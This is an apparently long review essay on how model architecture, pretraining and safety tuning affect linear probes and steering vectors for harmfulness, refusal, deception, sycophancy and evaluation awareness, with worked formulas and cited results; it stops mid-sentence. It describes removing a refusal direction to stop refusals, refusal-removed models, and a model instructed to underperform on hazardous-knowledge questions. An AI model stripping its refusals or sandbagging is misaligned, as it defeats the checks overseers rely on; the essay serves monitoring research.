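# How a language model's architecture, pretraining and safety tuning affect linear probes and activation steering for safety concepts

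## Probes, steering vectors and the stages of model training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which often hold information that never reaches the output. Texts with a given concept, such as harmful requests or true statements, tend to have activations that lie further along some direction in the space of activations than texts without it. A linear probe detects the concept by taking the dot product of this direction with an activation, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Activation steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a direction to the activations while the model runs.

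Both techniques appeal to safety researchers because a model's written output can be misleading and a probe takes much less compute than a separate monitoring model. Both also require access to a model's internals, so researchers use models whose weights anyone can download, and often study just one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) examines three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Such findings may not hold in a model with a different design, training text or safety training, since any of these differences could change the direction that represents a concept, weaken it, or tie it to another concept.

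### The residual stream

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Google's Gemma-3-12B has 48, according to Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A layer does not replace a token's vector. It adds something to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for token t at layer l as

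h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Attn(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

The attention term, Attn, brings in information from the current token and the tokens before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms one token's vector at a time. The running sum h is the residual stream. Most probes read it, and most steering vectors change it, at one chosen layer.

Since attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, the vector at a late token can carry information about the whole text up to that point. This is why so many probes read the last token. Chat models wrap the user's instruction in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that show where one speaker stops and the other begins, so "the last token" can mean the end of the instruction or the end of the template that follows it. Zhao and colleagues compared these two positions, both of which can carry information about the complete request. In three chat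 models, activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the template grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Consistent with this pattern, Llama-3-Instruct-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% when the researchers left out the closing template tokens.

A probe has to give one score for a text with many tokens, so researchers also choose how to pool the tokens' activations. They can use only the last token or average over all tokens. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, takes each dimension's highest value across the prompt. Attention pooling learns a weight for each token together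 with the probe. Bajwa and Poesio also restrict the probe to the tokens where the behaviour occurs, which for sycophancy are the tokens in the model's reply.

The effects of these choices can be mistaken for differences between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used last-token probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in six models. In five, separation peaked in the middle or late layers. In Nemotron3-49B, the probe worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest. The later layers may encode the information at other tokens, so this result alone doesn't show that they lack the concept.

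### How a model comes to be a chat assistant

The architecture fixes the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the form of the attention computation. The weights start out random. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token across a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. It has no chat template and has not yet been trained to answer or refuse requests.

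The stages after pretraining are called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference training moves it towards answers that human or automated raters preferred. Safety tuning teaches it to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour, and may not be a separate step, since refusals can be mixed into the data for the other stages. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes SFT models, which have had only supervised fine-tuning on example answers, from instruct models, which have been through every stage. For Llama-3.1-8B, it compares the base model with an SFT version trained on the public Tulu 3 data and with Meta's Instruct release. The distinction is useful because base and instruct models differ by every post-training stage, so safety tuning is only one possible cause if a direction differs between them.

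Refusal-removed models, which their users often call "abliterated", are a third version to compare. They are tuned models whose weights have been edited so that they no longer refuse. They keep most of the effects of post-training, which makes them a better test of what refusal in particular contributes. Llorente-Saguer's main comparison uses one base, one instruction-tuned and one refusal-removed model from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), all with between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters.

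Base models are hard to compare with chat models on the same input because they have no chat template. Llorente-Saguer therefore fed all twelve models the bare prompt in the main analysis. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also uses bare prompts, and drops the start token so that every model receives exactly the same tokens. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but the chat models then run on input unlike the conversations they process in use. Zhao and colleagues' result with the missing template tokens suggests that this could matter.

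### Early probes and steering vectors

Linear probes began with image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer of an image network and left the network unchanged. In their trained networks, the classes became easier to separate with almost every layer. But in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error still fell from 8% on the input to 2% on later features. A successful probe therefore does not prove that training created the distinction it detects, because layers with random weights can also make a distinction in the input easier to read off.

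In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) probed LLaMA-7B for truthfulness and then used the results to change the model's answers. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions. They fitted one probe to each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention step. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, and many did no better than chance. In Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, shifting the best heads' activations along their truthful directions during generation raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Larger shifts made the answers less helpful.

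Contrastive activation addition moved the intervention to the residual stream. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions, identical except for the answer letter at the end. They averaged the difference in activations at that letter and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.86 with it added. The corresponding probabilities for sycophancy were 0.63, 0.56 and 0.60. Subtracting the sycophancy vector therefore reduced the behaviour on this test, but adding it did not increase it, although the researchers claim in the paper's summary that steering has an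 effect in both directions for all seven behaviours.

Most of this work stayed within one line of models, but Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, removing one direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the claim of a single direction. It fitted separate directions for eleven sets of refusals and found that they differed. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or vague requests. However, steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

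### Fitting a direction

Take one layer and one pooling method, and a set of texts with labels: 1 if the concept is present, 0 if it is absent. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the average activations of the two classes. The mean-difference direction is

v = μ₁ − μ₀

and the probe score of a new activation h is the dot product v·h. Fitting it takes two averages and a subtraction. It takes no account of how widely the examples scatter around those averages.

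A logistic-regression probe learns its direction w and an offset b from the labels. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and the fitting procedure adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for texts without it. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. With a few thousand weights and a few hundred examples, the probe could otherwise separate the training texts by accident.

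The Fisher discriminant corrects the mean difference for scatter:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each dimension varies inside a class and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to dimensions where examples of the same class spread widely. Sadeghi and Becker note that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data. Activations have more dimensions than most datasets have examples, and in that case Σ has no inverse. They therefore replace Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A small λ keeps the result close to the original formula, while a large λ moves it towards the plain mean difference.

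Steering by addition is the simplest formula of all:

h becomes h + a v

The number a sets the steering strength, and a negative a steers in the opposite direction. Comparing vectors or models requires a common unit of strength. Bajwa and Poesio scale each vector so that a = 1 shifts activations by the gap between the two class averages. Sadeghi and Becker instead choose the strength at which the model's predictions on neutral sentences change by a fixed amount, so that no vector looks better merely because it disturbs the model more. Panickssery and colleagues had to limit their multipliers because strong steering degraded the text.

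### A worked example, and how to score it

Two measures of probe performance recur in this literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. TPR at 1% FPR, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, is the share of harmful texts the probe flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts.

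Suppose activations have two dimensions and average (0, 0) for texts without the concept and (2, 1) for texts with it. Within each class, the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances 4 and 0.25. The mean difference is (2, 1). Dividing each entry by its variance gives the Fisher direction, (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

The average scores of the two classes are 5 apart along both the mean difference (2·2 + 1·1 = 5) and the Fisher direction (0.5·2 + 4·1 = 5). But scores within each class vary more along the mean difference, where the variance is 2²·4 + 1²·0.25 = 16.25 (standard deviation 4.03), than along the Fisher direction, where it is 0.5²·4 + 4²·0.25 = 5 (standard deviation 2.24). If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(d / (√2·σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, d is the gap between the class averages and σ is the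 standard deviation within each class. TPR at 1% FPR uses a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the negative class's average score.

| Direction | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (2, 1) | 1.24 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Fisher (0.5, 4) | 2.24 | 0.94 | 46% |

The first coordinate has the larger gap between the classes, but it is so noisy that the second, with half the gap, is worth more to a detector. (The Fisher direction would be an odd one to steer along: it would push an activation far up the second coordinate, past where texts with the concept lie, which is one reason the best probe may not steer best.)

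A monitor using this probe, which has an AUROC of 0.94, would raise about 1,000 false alarms on 100,000 harmless messages and still miss more than half of the harmful ones. AUROC can stay high even when a probe performs poorly at low false-alarm rates, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. Llorente-Saguer found a wider gap between AUROC and detection in a publicly available safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, which also had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Among the probes, two fitting methods had nearly equal average AUROCs, 0.982 and 0.975, but caught 79.7% and 70.6% of harmful prompts.

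TPR at 1% FPR can also be unreliable on small test sets, because the threshold depends on only a few harmless texts. If a test set has 500 harmless texts, the five highest-scoring ones set the threshold, and another sample could shift it considerably. A gap of a few points in TPR between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless the test set is large. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) criticizes all single-threshold metrics on these grounds and favors the area under the ROC curve between 0.1% and 10% FPR, computed on a logarithmic scale.

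### Comparing two directions

Researchers compare two directions u and v by their cosine similarity, (u·v) / (|u||v|), where |u| is the length of u. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. The angle between them is the inverse cosine of this similarity. In the example, the cosine similarity is 5 / (2.24 × 4.03) = 0.55, so the angle is about 56 degrees. The directions differ widely even though both came from the same data in the same model. So an angle between two models' directions has a clear meaning only if researchers fitted both directions in the same way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* meets this condition. It uses "rotation" to mean the angle between a base model's mean-difference direction and its successor's, computed on the same prompts at the same layer.

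The angle between two directions is, on its own, a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, with a cosine typically about 0.03 in magnitude. Llorente-Saguer found that two ways of pooling the same model's activations gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.29. These directions are far more alike than random ones, though that is a weak test because activations do not fill their space evenly. Despite the wide angle, each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 when applied to activations pooled the other way.

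### The concepts, and what counts as a result

Harmfulness is a property of the request, while refusal is how the model responds to it. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by appending a question, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, to harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

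Truthfulness usually has a narrow meaning. Li and colleagues say that their dataset covers only the avoidance of common misconceptions, and Du and colleagues use simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. Sycophancy is deferring to a user's stated belief instead of answering accurately. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use.

Deception has the least settled meaning of the six. Bajwa and Poesio train their deception probe on the same true sentences placed after either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) examine software agents that carry out tasks such as returning a purchase, and compare what the agent tells the user with the record of what it did. They label falsification, concealment and equivocation without judging intent. Deception probes trained on the two studies'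 data might therefore measure largely different things.

For any of these concepts, a change of model can affect both probe accuracy and steering effect. Probe accuracy is how well a direction detects the concept, preferably in an out-of-distribution test. Steering effect is how much adding the direction changes behaviour. A direction can detect a concept well but have little steering effect. Nguyen and colleagues' best probe for evaluation awareness reached an AUROC of 0.829. When they instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along their probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

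The remaining outcome is concept contamination, in which a direction built for one concept also responds to another or changes it. Some contamination comes from the data. In one popular dataset, nearly all the harmful prompts end in a full stop, while most of the harmless prompts in the dataset usually paired with it do not, so Llorente-Saguer had to strip the punctuation to keep a probe from learning full stops. To avoid confusing sycophancy with agreement, Bajwa and Poesio included replies that agree with a user who is right, which a probe that detected only agreement would flag as sycophantic. Contamination of this kind would probably appear in every model tested on the same data. Contamination can also come from the model, if safety tuning has closely linked harmfulness and refusal, and it should then vary with training. The two sources are hard to distinguish in a single model.

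## Theories of why training shapes linear directions

Whether a change in training should move a concept's direction depends on why the model has that direction. Most accounts start from the linear representation hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts have an approximate direction, from a strong version, in which nearly all do. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. The weak version has plenty of support, but it fits almost any result about a particular concept in a particular model, so making predictions requires a more exact account of what a direction is and how training produces it.

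### What it means for a concept to be linear

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use "linear" in three senses. It can mean that pairs of words which differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by vectors that point the same way. It can mean that a linear probe measures the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else. Their theory connects these senses at the model's last step, where it turns the final vector λ for a text into a probability for each possible next word:

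P(word y | text) ∝ exp(λ·γ(y))

Here γ(y) is a vector that the model stores for word y. If all the word pairs for gender differ along one direction, γ_W, then the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are a positive multiple of λ·γ_W, so γ_W works as a probe. A steering vector must raise λ·γ_W while leaving λ·γ_Z unchanged for every concept Z that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalization. This vector generally differs from γ_W, so the best probe may not be the best steering vector even if the hypothesis is exactly true.

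Training does not fix the angles between these directions, at least at the last layer, so two models can behave identically even if the angle between two concepts' directions differs. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the dot products λ·γ unchanged, and therefore every prediction too. For example, suppose γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (0, 1), which are at a right angle. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), it leaves γ_W where it is and moves γ_Z to (1, 1), which reduces the angle between them to 45 degrees.

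Park and colleagues respond by choosing a measure of angle under which independently variable concepts are at right angles. They call it a causal inner product. If one concept's value for a random word in the vocabulary reveals nothing about another's, they show that one such measure is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Other measures also satisfy the condition, and they have no principle for choosing among them. With this one, the steering vector for W is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, which has the same form as the Fisher discriminant but uses a different covariance.

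They tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or semantic relations between words. For 26 of these, the differences between paired words pointed in more similar directions than the differences between random pairs. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not separate them. After "Long live the", steering towards female made "queen" the most likely next word.

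These are favourable cases because a single word can reveal each of the concepts, which is hardly true of deception or harmfulness. The theory also covers only the last layer, and many safety probes read earlier ones. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal, and tests over 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, reports that the right angles they found appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. If that is correct, a right angle under this measure is poor evidence that two concepts are independent.

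### Why next-word training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) offers an explanation of where linear directions come from. It treats language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. A text determines some of these concepts and leaves others open, and the next word determines them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes royalty but leaves gender open until "king" or "queen" follows. The language model has to learn how likely each full combination of concepts is, given the preceding text.

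In the simplest case, the odds of a concept don't depend on the other concepts. All word pairs that differ only in gender then have the same log-odds after any text that doesn't determine gender. Each pair's log-odds is the dot product of the text's vector with the difference between the two words' vectors, so these differences must be parallel, apart from any component orthogonal to these texts' vectors. But real concepts are rarely independent, so this can't be the whole explanation.

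The second argument concerns texts that do settle the concept. Words with the wrong gender should then have a probability near zero, and the formula for P reaches zero only if a dot product grows without limit. Training therefore keeps pushing. Let u be the vector for such a text, v the difference between the right word and the wrong one, and L = exp(−u·v) the loss. A step of gradient descent with step size η gives

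u becomes u + ηL v

v becomes v + ηL u

The sum u + v is thus multiplied by 1 + ηL, and the difference u − v by 1 − ηL. Because the sum grows and the difference does not, u and v come to point in the same direction. Every gender word pair goes through this process with the same text vectors, so the pairs also line up with one another. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem with convenient starting values.

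In simulations with three to seven concepts and the same number of dimensions, vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned more closely with the matching word direction than with unrelated ones, but less closely than in the simulations.

In this theory, a concept may lack a single direction if the pretraining text is not varied enough. In an example with three concepts, a model trained on too few kinds of text had one direction for the second concept when the first was present and another when it was absent. Training on a wider range of texts gave the second concept the same direction in both cases. By analogy, if a model saw toxic statements only in informal writing, its toxicity direction might not carry over to formal writing. The effect may be small in practice, since simulations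 that left out some of the texts still produced roughly linear directions.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure does not depend on a particular architecture. Their model has no layers, only a freely adjustable vector for each text and each word. Their result supports the claim that many architectures will have linear directions, but it gives little evidence about whether those directions will be equally easy to find or lie at the same depth.

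### More concepts than dimensions

A real model has a few thousand dimensions and probably represents many more concepts than that. Storing more concepts than dimensions is called superposition, and it requires the concepts' directions to overlap.

The smallest interesting case is three concepts in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

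The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so a push of 1 along u₁ raises the first concept's score by 1 and lowers each of the other two by 0.5. The three directions add up to zero, so the changes in the three scores add up to zero for any push. Raising one score by 1 therefore lowers the sum of the other two by 1.

Overlap between directions harms detection less than steering, which has side effects every time. If only the first concept is present, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first two are present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer in both cases and fails only when all three concepts are present and the scores cancel to 0. Overlap therefore does little harm to a detector if the concepts rarely occur together. How often they do depends on the training text.

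Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions overlap so little that moving along one barely changes the score along another, but the small overlaps add up. If 100 other concepts were present with random signs, the error in a score would be about 0.3.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this overlap in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. A d-dimensional space can have at most d directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more independent concepts than dimensions, no causal inner product can put all their directions at right angles. The hypothesis keeps the linear directions but drops the assumption that each concept can be controlled independently.

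The hypothesis concerns the difference between a single prompt's activations with and without an instruction to express some concept. This difference is a sum of contributions from many concepts, and it forms the axis of the cylinder in the hypothesis's name. A steering vector averaged over many prompts will usually point somewhat to the side of this axis. Depending on the side, the sideways part of the vector brings the concept out sooner or holds it back. One cannot tell from the difference vector which sides help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same vector. In the plane above, for example, adding the first concept gives the same result as subtracting the other two.

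In tests of 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, reducing the sideways part of the steering vector raised the steering strength needed for the concept to appear and kept the text coherent for longer. This matches the hypothesis, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, and under almost any theory a shorter vector should have a weaker effect.

Another test compared pairs of prompts for the same concept in Gemma-2B-IT to see whether prompts with similar difference vectors start to express the concept at similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. The hypothesis predicts this result too, but noisy measurement could also explain it, since a language model judged when the concept had appeared.

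Braun compared behaviours across 36 datasets in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable for those whose training differences pointed in similar directions. This pattern across behaviours is compatible with Gao and colleagues' expectation that steering will be predictable on average but unpredictable for a single prompt.

### Concepts or the model's own answers

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, doubt that probes and steering vectors for behaviours such as correctness or safety represent those concepts. They group a model's possible continuations of a question by the answer each one reaches, and call each group an answer basin and its total probability the basin's mass. They propose that after a model reads a candidate answer, its activation lies further along a shared direction if the model was more likely to give that answer.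 A probe for correct answers would then work only because the model usually gives them a higher probability than wrong ones.

To test this, they trained two kinds of correctness probe, both on accurate labels. One kind learned from questions where the model favoured the correct answer, the other from questions where it favoured a wrong one. If both kinds had learned to detect correctness, both should have picked correct answers on new questions. They compared the probes with a baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability. In four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, on multiple-choice questions about science, social bias and safety, the first kind always beat the baseline and the second always did worse.

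Some probes were trained only on wrong answers, to score the likelier of two wrong answers higher. On science questions, one such probe in Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the best probe trained without this restriction and 50.0% for the baseline. Similarly, steering Gemma-3-4B with a single vector, built from correct answers minus wrong ones, favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

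This is strong evidence against a direction that represents whether an answer is correct regardless of what the model believes. It is weaker evidence against a direction that represents what the model believes is correct, because on a multiple-choice question the model will nearly always prefer the answer it believes is correct. The effect is also smaller when the model reasons in writing. On maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the two probes were right on 78.7% and 70.7% of 188 test questions, a difference of 15 questions.

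It is unclear how far the hypothesis applies to probes that detect harm in a user's request, because the model has not yet produced an answer to score. The closest equivalent is whether the model refuses or complies. However, Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction group by harmfulness more than by refusal, which counts against extending the hypothesis this way.

### Whether separately trained models converge

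In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and learn from more data and tasks, even if their designs differ, because they all model the same reality.

Two models' representations are "similar" here if they place the same inputs close together, even if the individual numbers differ. Two models could have the same distances between inputs but unrelated axes, so even with complete convergence, researchers could not copy a probe from Llama into Qwen. They would first have to fit a map between the two spaces, and the map may work only for concepts covered by the texts used to fit it.

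*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two models' representations are the same up to a rotation, the angles between concept directions must match across the models, but the angles can differ if the representations are the same only up to an invertible linear map, as in the example with the 45-degree angle.

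### What the theories predict when the model changes

The predictions below are inferences from the theories. For safety tuning, the answer-basin row treats refusing and complying as two answers.

| Theory | Different pretraining data | Safety tuning | Different model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inner product | Angles between directions can change without a change in behaviour | The same | Directions match at best after a linear map, and angles need not match |
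| Origins of linearity | Concepts that seldom vary separately become coupled | Harmfulness keeps its direction; refusal becomes coupled to it if the two always occur together | Linear directions appear in every family trained on similar text |
| Superposition and cylindrical hypothesis | Concepts overlap more if they rarely occur together | Side effects of steering change, even where probes still work | More dimensions mean less overlap, and side effects differ |
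| Answer-basin hypothesis | Directions follow what the model has come to believe, including its errors | Directions follow the probability of refusal | Models with the same answer preferences behave alike, whatever their design |
| Convergence | Little effect if the data are broad | Little effect on how the model arranges inputs | Distances and angles match, more closely in larger models |

The two theories' predictions differ most for safety tuning. On Jiang and colleagues' account, next-word prediction should already give a base model a harmfulness direction, because harmful and harmless requests have different continuations in ordinary text. Editing the weights to stop refusals should leave that direction largely intact. If the answer-basin hypothesis extends to refusal, the direction should be weak in the base model, strengthen with safety tuning and fade in a model whose refusals have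 been removed. If tuning only moves the harmfulness direction closer to the refusal direction, the result would fit both accounts, because tuning data that always pair harm with refusal would couple the two concepts on Jiang and colleagues' account too. Harmful requests that a tuned model answers are a better test, because they involve harm without refusal.

If models converge on the same distances between inputs, the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions should be similar in Llama and Qwen. Park and colleagues' argument about the causal inner product gives no reason to expect this, but it doesn't rule it out, since gradient descent may reach some of the equivalent solutions more often than others. Similar angles would therefore support convergence, and different angles would be evidence against it, but they wouldn't show that the models understand the concepts differently.

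The origins account and superposition both imply that removing most examples of a concept from the pretraining data should leave it more entangled with other concepts. Convergence suggests little change, but only when the data is broad, and data filtered to remove one concept may not be broad enough. Experiments that vary the pretraining data can test these predictions directly.

Model size is less useful for choosing between the theories, because all three give reason to expect better results from probes in larger models. Larger models should have more similar representations if convergence is right, and less overlap between features if superposition is the main problem. They also answer more questions correctly, so the answer-basin hypothesis predicts that their correctness probes will fail less often.

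## Tests within one model: how the method changes the score

Suppose a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.80 in one model and 0.70 in another. The gap could come from the models' designs, their training or the method. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing only how researchers fit a deception probe and pool its tokens can move the AUROC by 0.15. Changing the layer or prompt can also reverse which of two models looks easier to steer.

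### Two estimators and three pooling methods

Using only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio fitted directions by mean difference or logistic regression, and pooled tokens by taking the last one, averaging, or learning attention weights. Attention pooling works only with logistic regression, so there are five probes. They studied deception, sycophancy and high-stakes awareness, which concerns whether a conversation could have serious real-world consequences.

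They then tested the probes on data unlike the training data. The deception probes were tested on AI Liar (54 examples) and Roleplaying (742 examples). In AI Liar, the assistant's answer is identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the instructions before it make it a lie, whereas in Roleplaying the answers differ. The high-stakes probes were trained on short synthetic requests and tested on real conversations. The sycophancy probes were trained on factual claims about cities, translations, companies and other topics, and tested on sums. The table gives the AUROC of each probe.

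| Probe | Deception, AI Liar | Deception, Roleplaying | High stakes, real conversations | Sycophancy, sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Mean difference, average | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

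On any one test set, the best and worst probes' scores differ by 0.08 to 0.17, and no probe is best on every set. The last-token mean-difference probe ranks near the bottom for high stakes and at the top for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to the data. Evidence of high stakes can appear anywhere in a conversation. Their sycophancy replies follow a template such as "I think 18 - 12 = 5", where only the end shows whether the assistant has given in to the user, so averaging over tokens dilutes the evidence.

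The test set affects the score more than the probe does. Averaged logistic regression scores 0.974 on one deception set and 0.706 on the other.

For steering, they used the three directions that don't rely on the last token. Their main measure starts with a transcript that lacks the behaviour, and asks the model whether, for example, the assistant was deceptive. Let D be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Steering only the tokens of the transcript gives the normalised indirect effect

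NIE = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

where D_with and D_without are the averages for unsteered transcripts with and without the behaviour. An NIE of 0 means that steering did nothing. An NIE of 1 means that it moved the answer as far as a real example of the behaviour would.

When the steering vectors were twice as long as the gap between the class averages, the mean difference had an NIE of 1.34 on the high-stakes conversations, compared with 0.68 for the attention direction and 0.32 for averaged logistic regression. The order was the same on Roleplaying, at 0.35, 0.21 and 0.04, so averaged logistic regression was the worst steering vector on both sets, although it was the best detector on both.

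For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. A mean difference detected it best, but the attention direction steered it best. On the sums, the attention direction had an NIE of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the mean difference. The mean difference's effect was also erratic, with an NIE of −0.92 at half the steering strength.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mean difference that scored best at detection used the last token, while the one Bajwa and Poesio steered with used the average over tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a different estimator works better for sycophancy or whether the direction just needs to be fitted at the token that matters. They also didn't measure how well the probes distinguish sycophantic agreement from agreement with a user who is right, so the sycophancy scores may partly reflect agreement in general.

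They also had the steered model write its own replies, which another language model rated from 1 to 10. On the high-stakes conversations, the vector with an NIE of 1.34 raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. On the sums, the mean difference raised the sycophancy rating from 1.04 to 9.42 at the same steering strength that gave an NIE of −0.92. Those replies were also much less coherent, and each rating is an average over only 24 replies that no human checked. Still, a vector's effect on how the model judges a transcript can differ greatly from its effect on what the model writes.

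### From the best probe to the mean difference

Comparing ready-made directions shows which one performs best, but not why. For example, according to Sadeghi and Becker, the AxBench benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trained probe and the mean difference can detect a concept equally well but differ when used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions running from one kind to the other, and tested each one for both detection and steering. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment (positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops), and the models were chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

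The series uses the regularised Fisher formula from the first section, which approaches the mean difference as λ grows, with each direction scaled to length 1:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. τ is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma, so the same raw λ would correct for scatter far more strongly in Gemma. They tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ and included the plain mean difference as the end point of the range.

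Measuring detection is simple: they computed each direction's AUROC on texts they had held back. Steering takes more steps. They added each direction at six strengths,

h becomes h + a|h|w

so that a sets the size of the push relative to the activation's own length |h|. At every strength they recorded the change in behaviour. For truthfulness this is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the strongest false answer. They also recorded a side effect, K, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions without steering (p₀) and with it (p_s):

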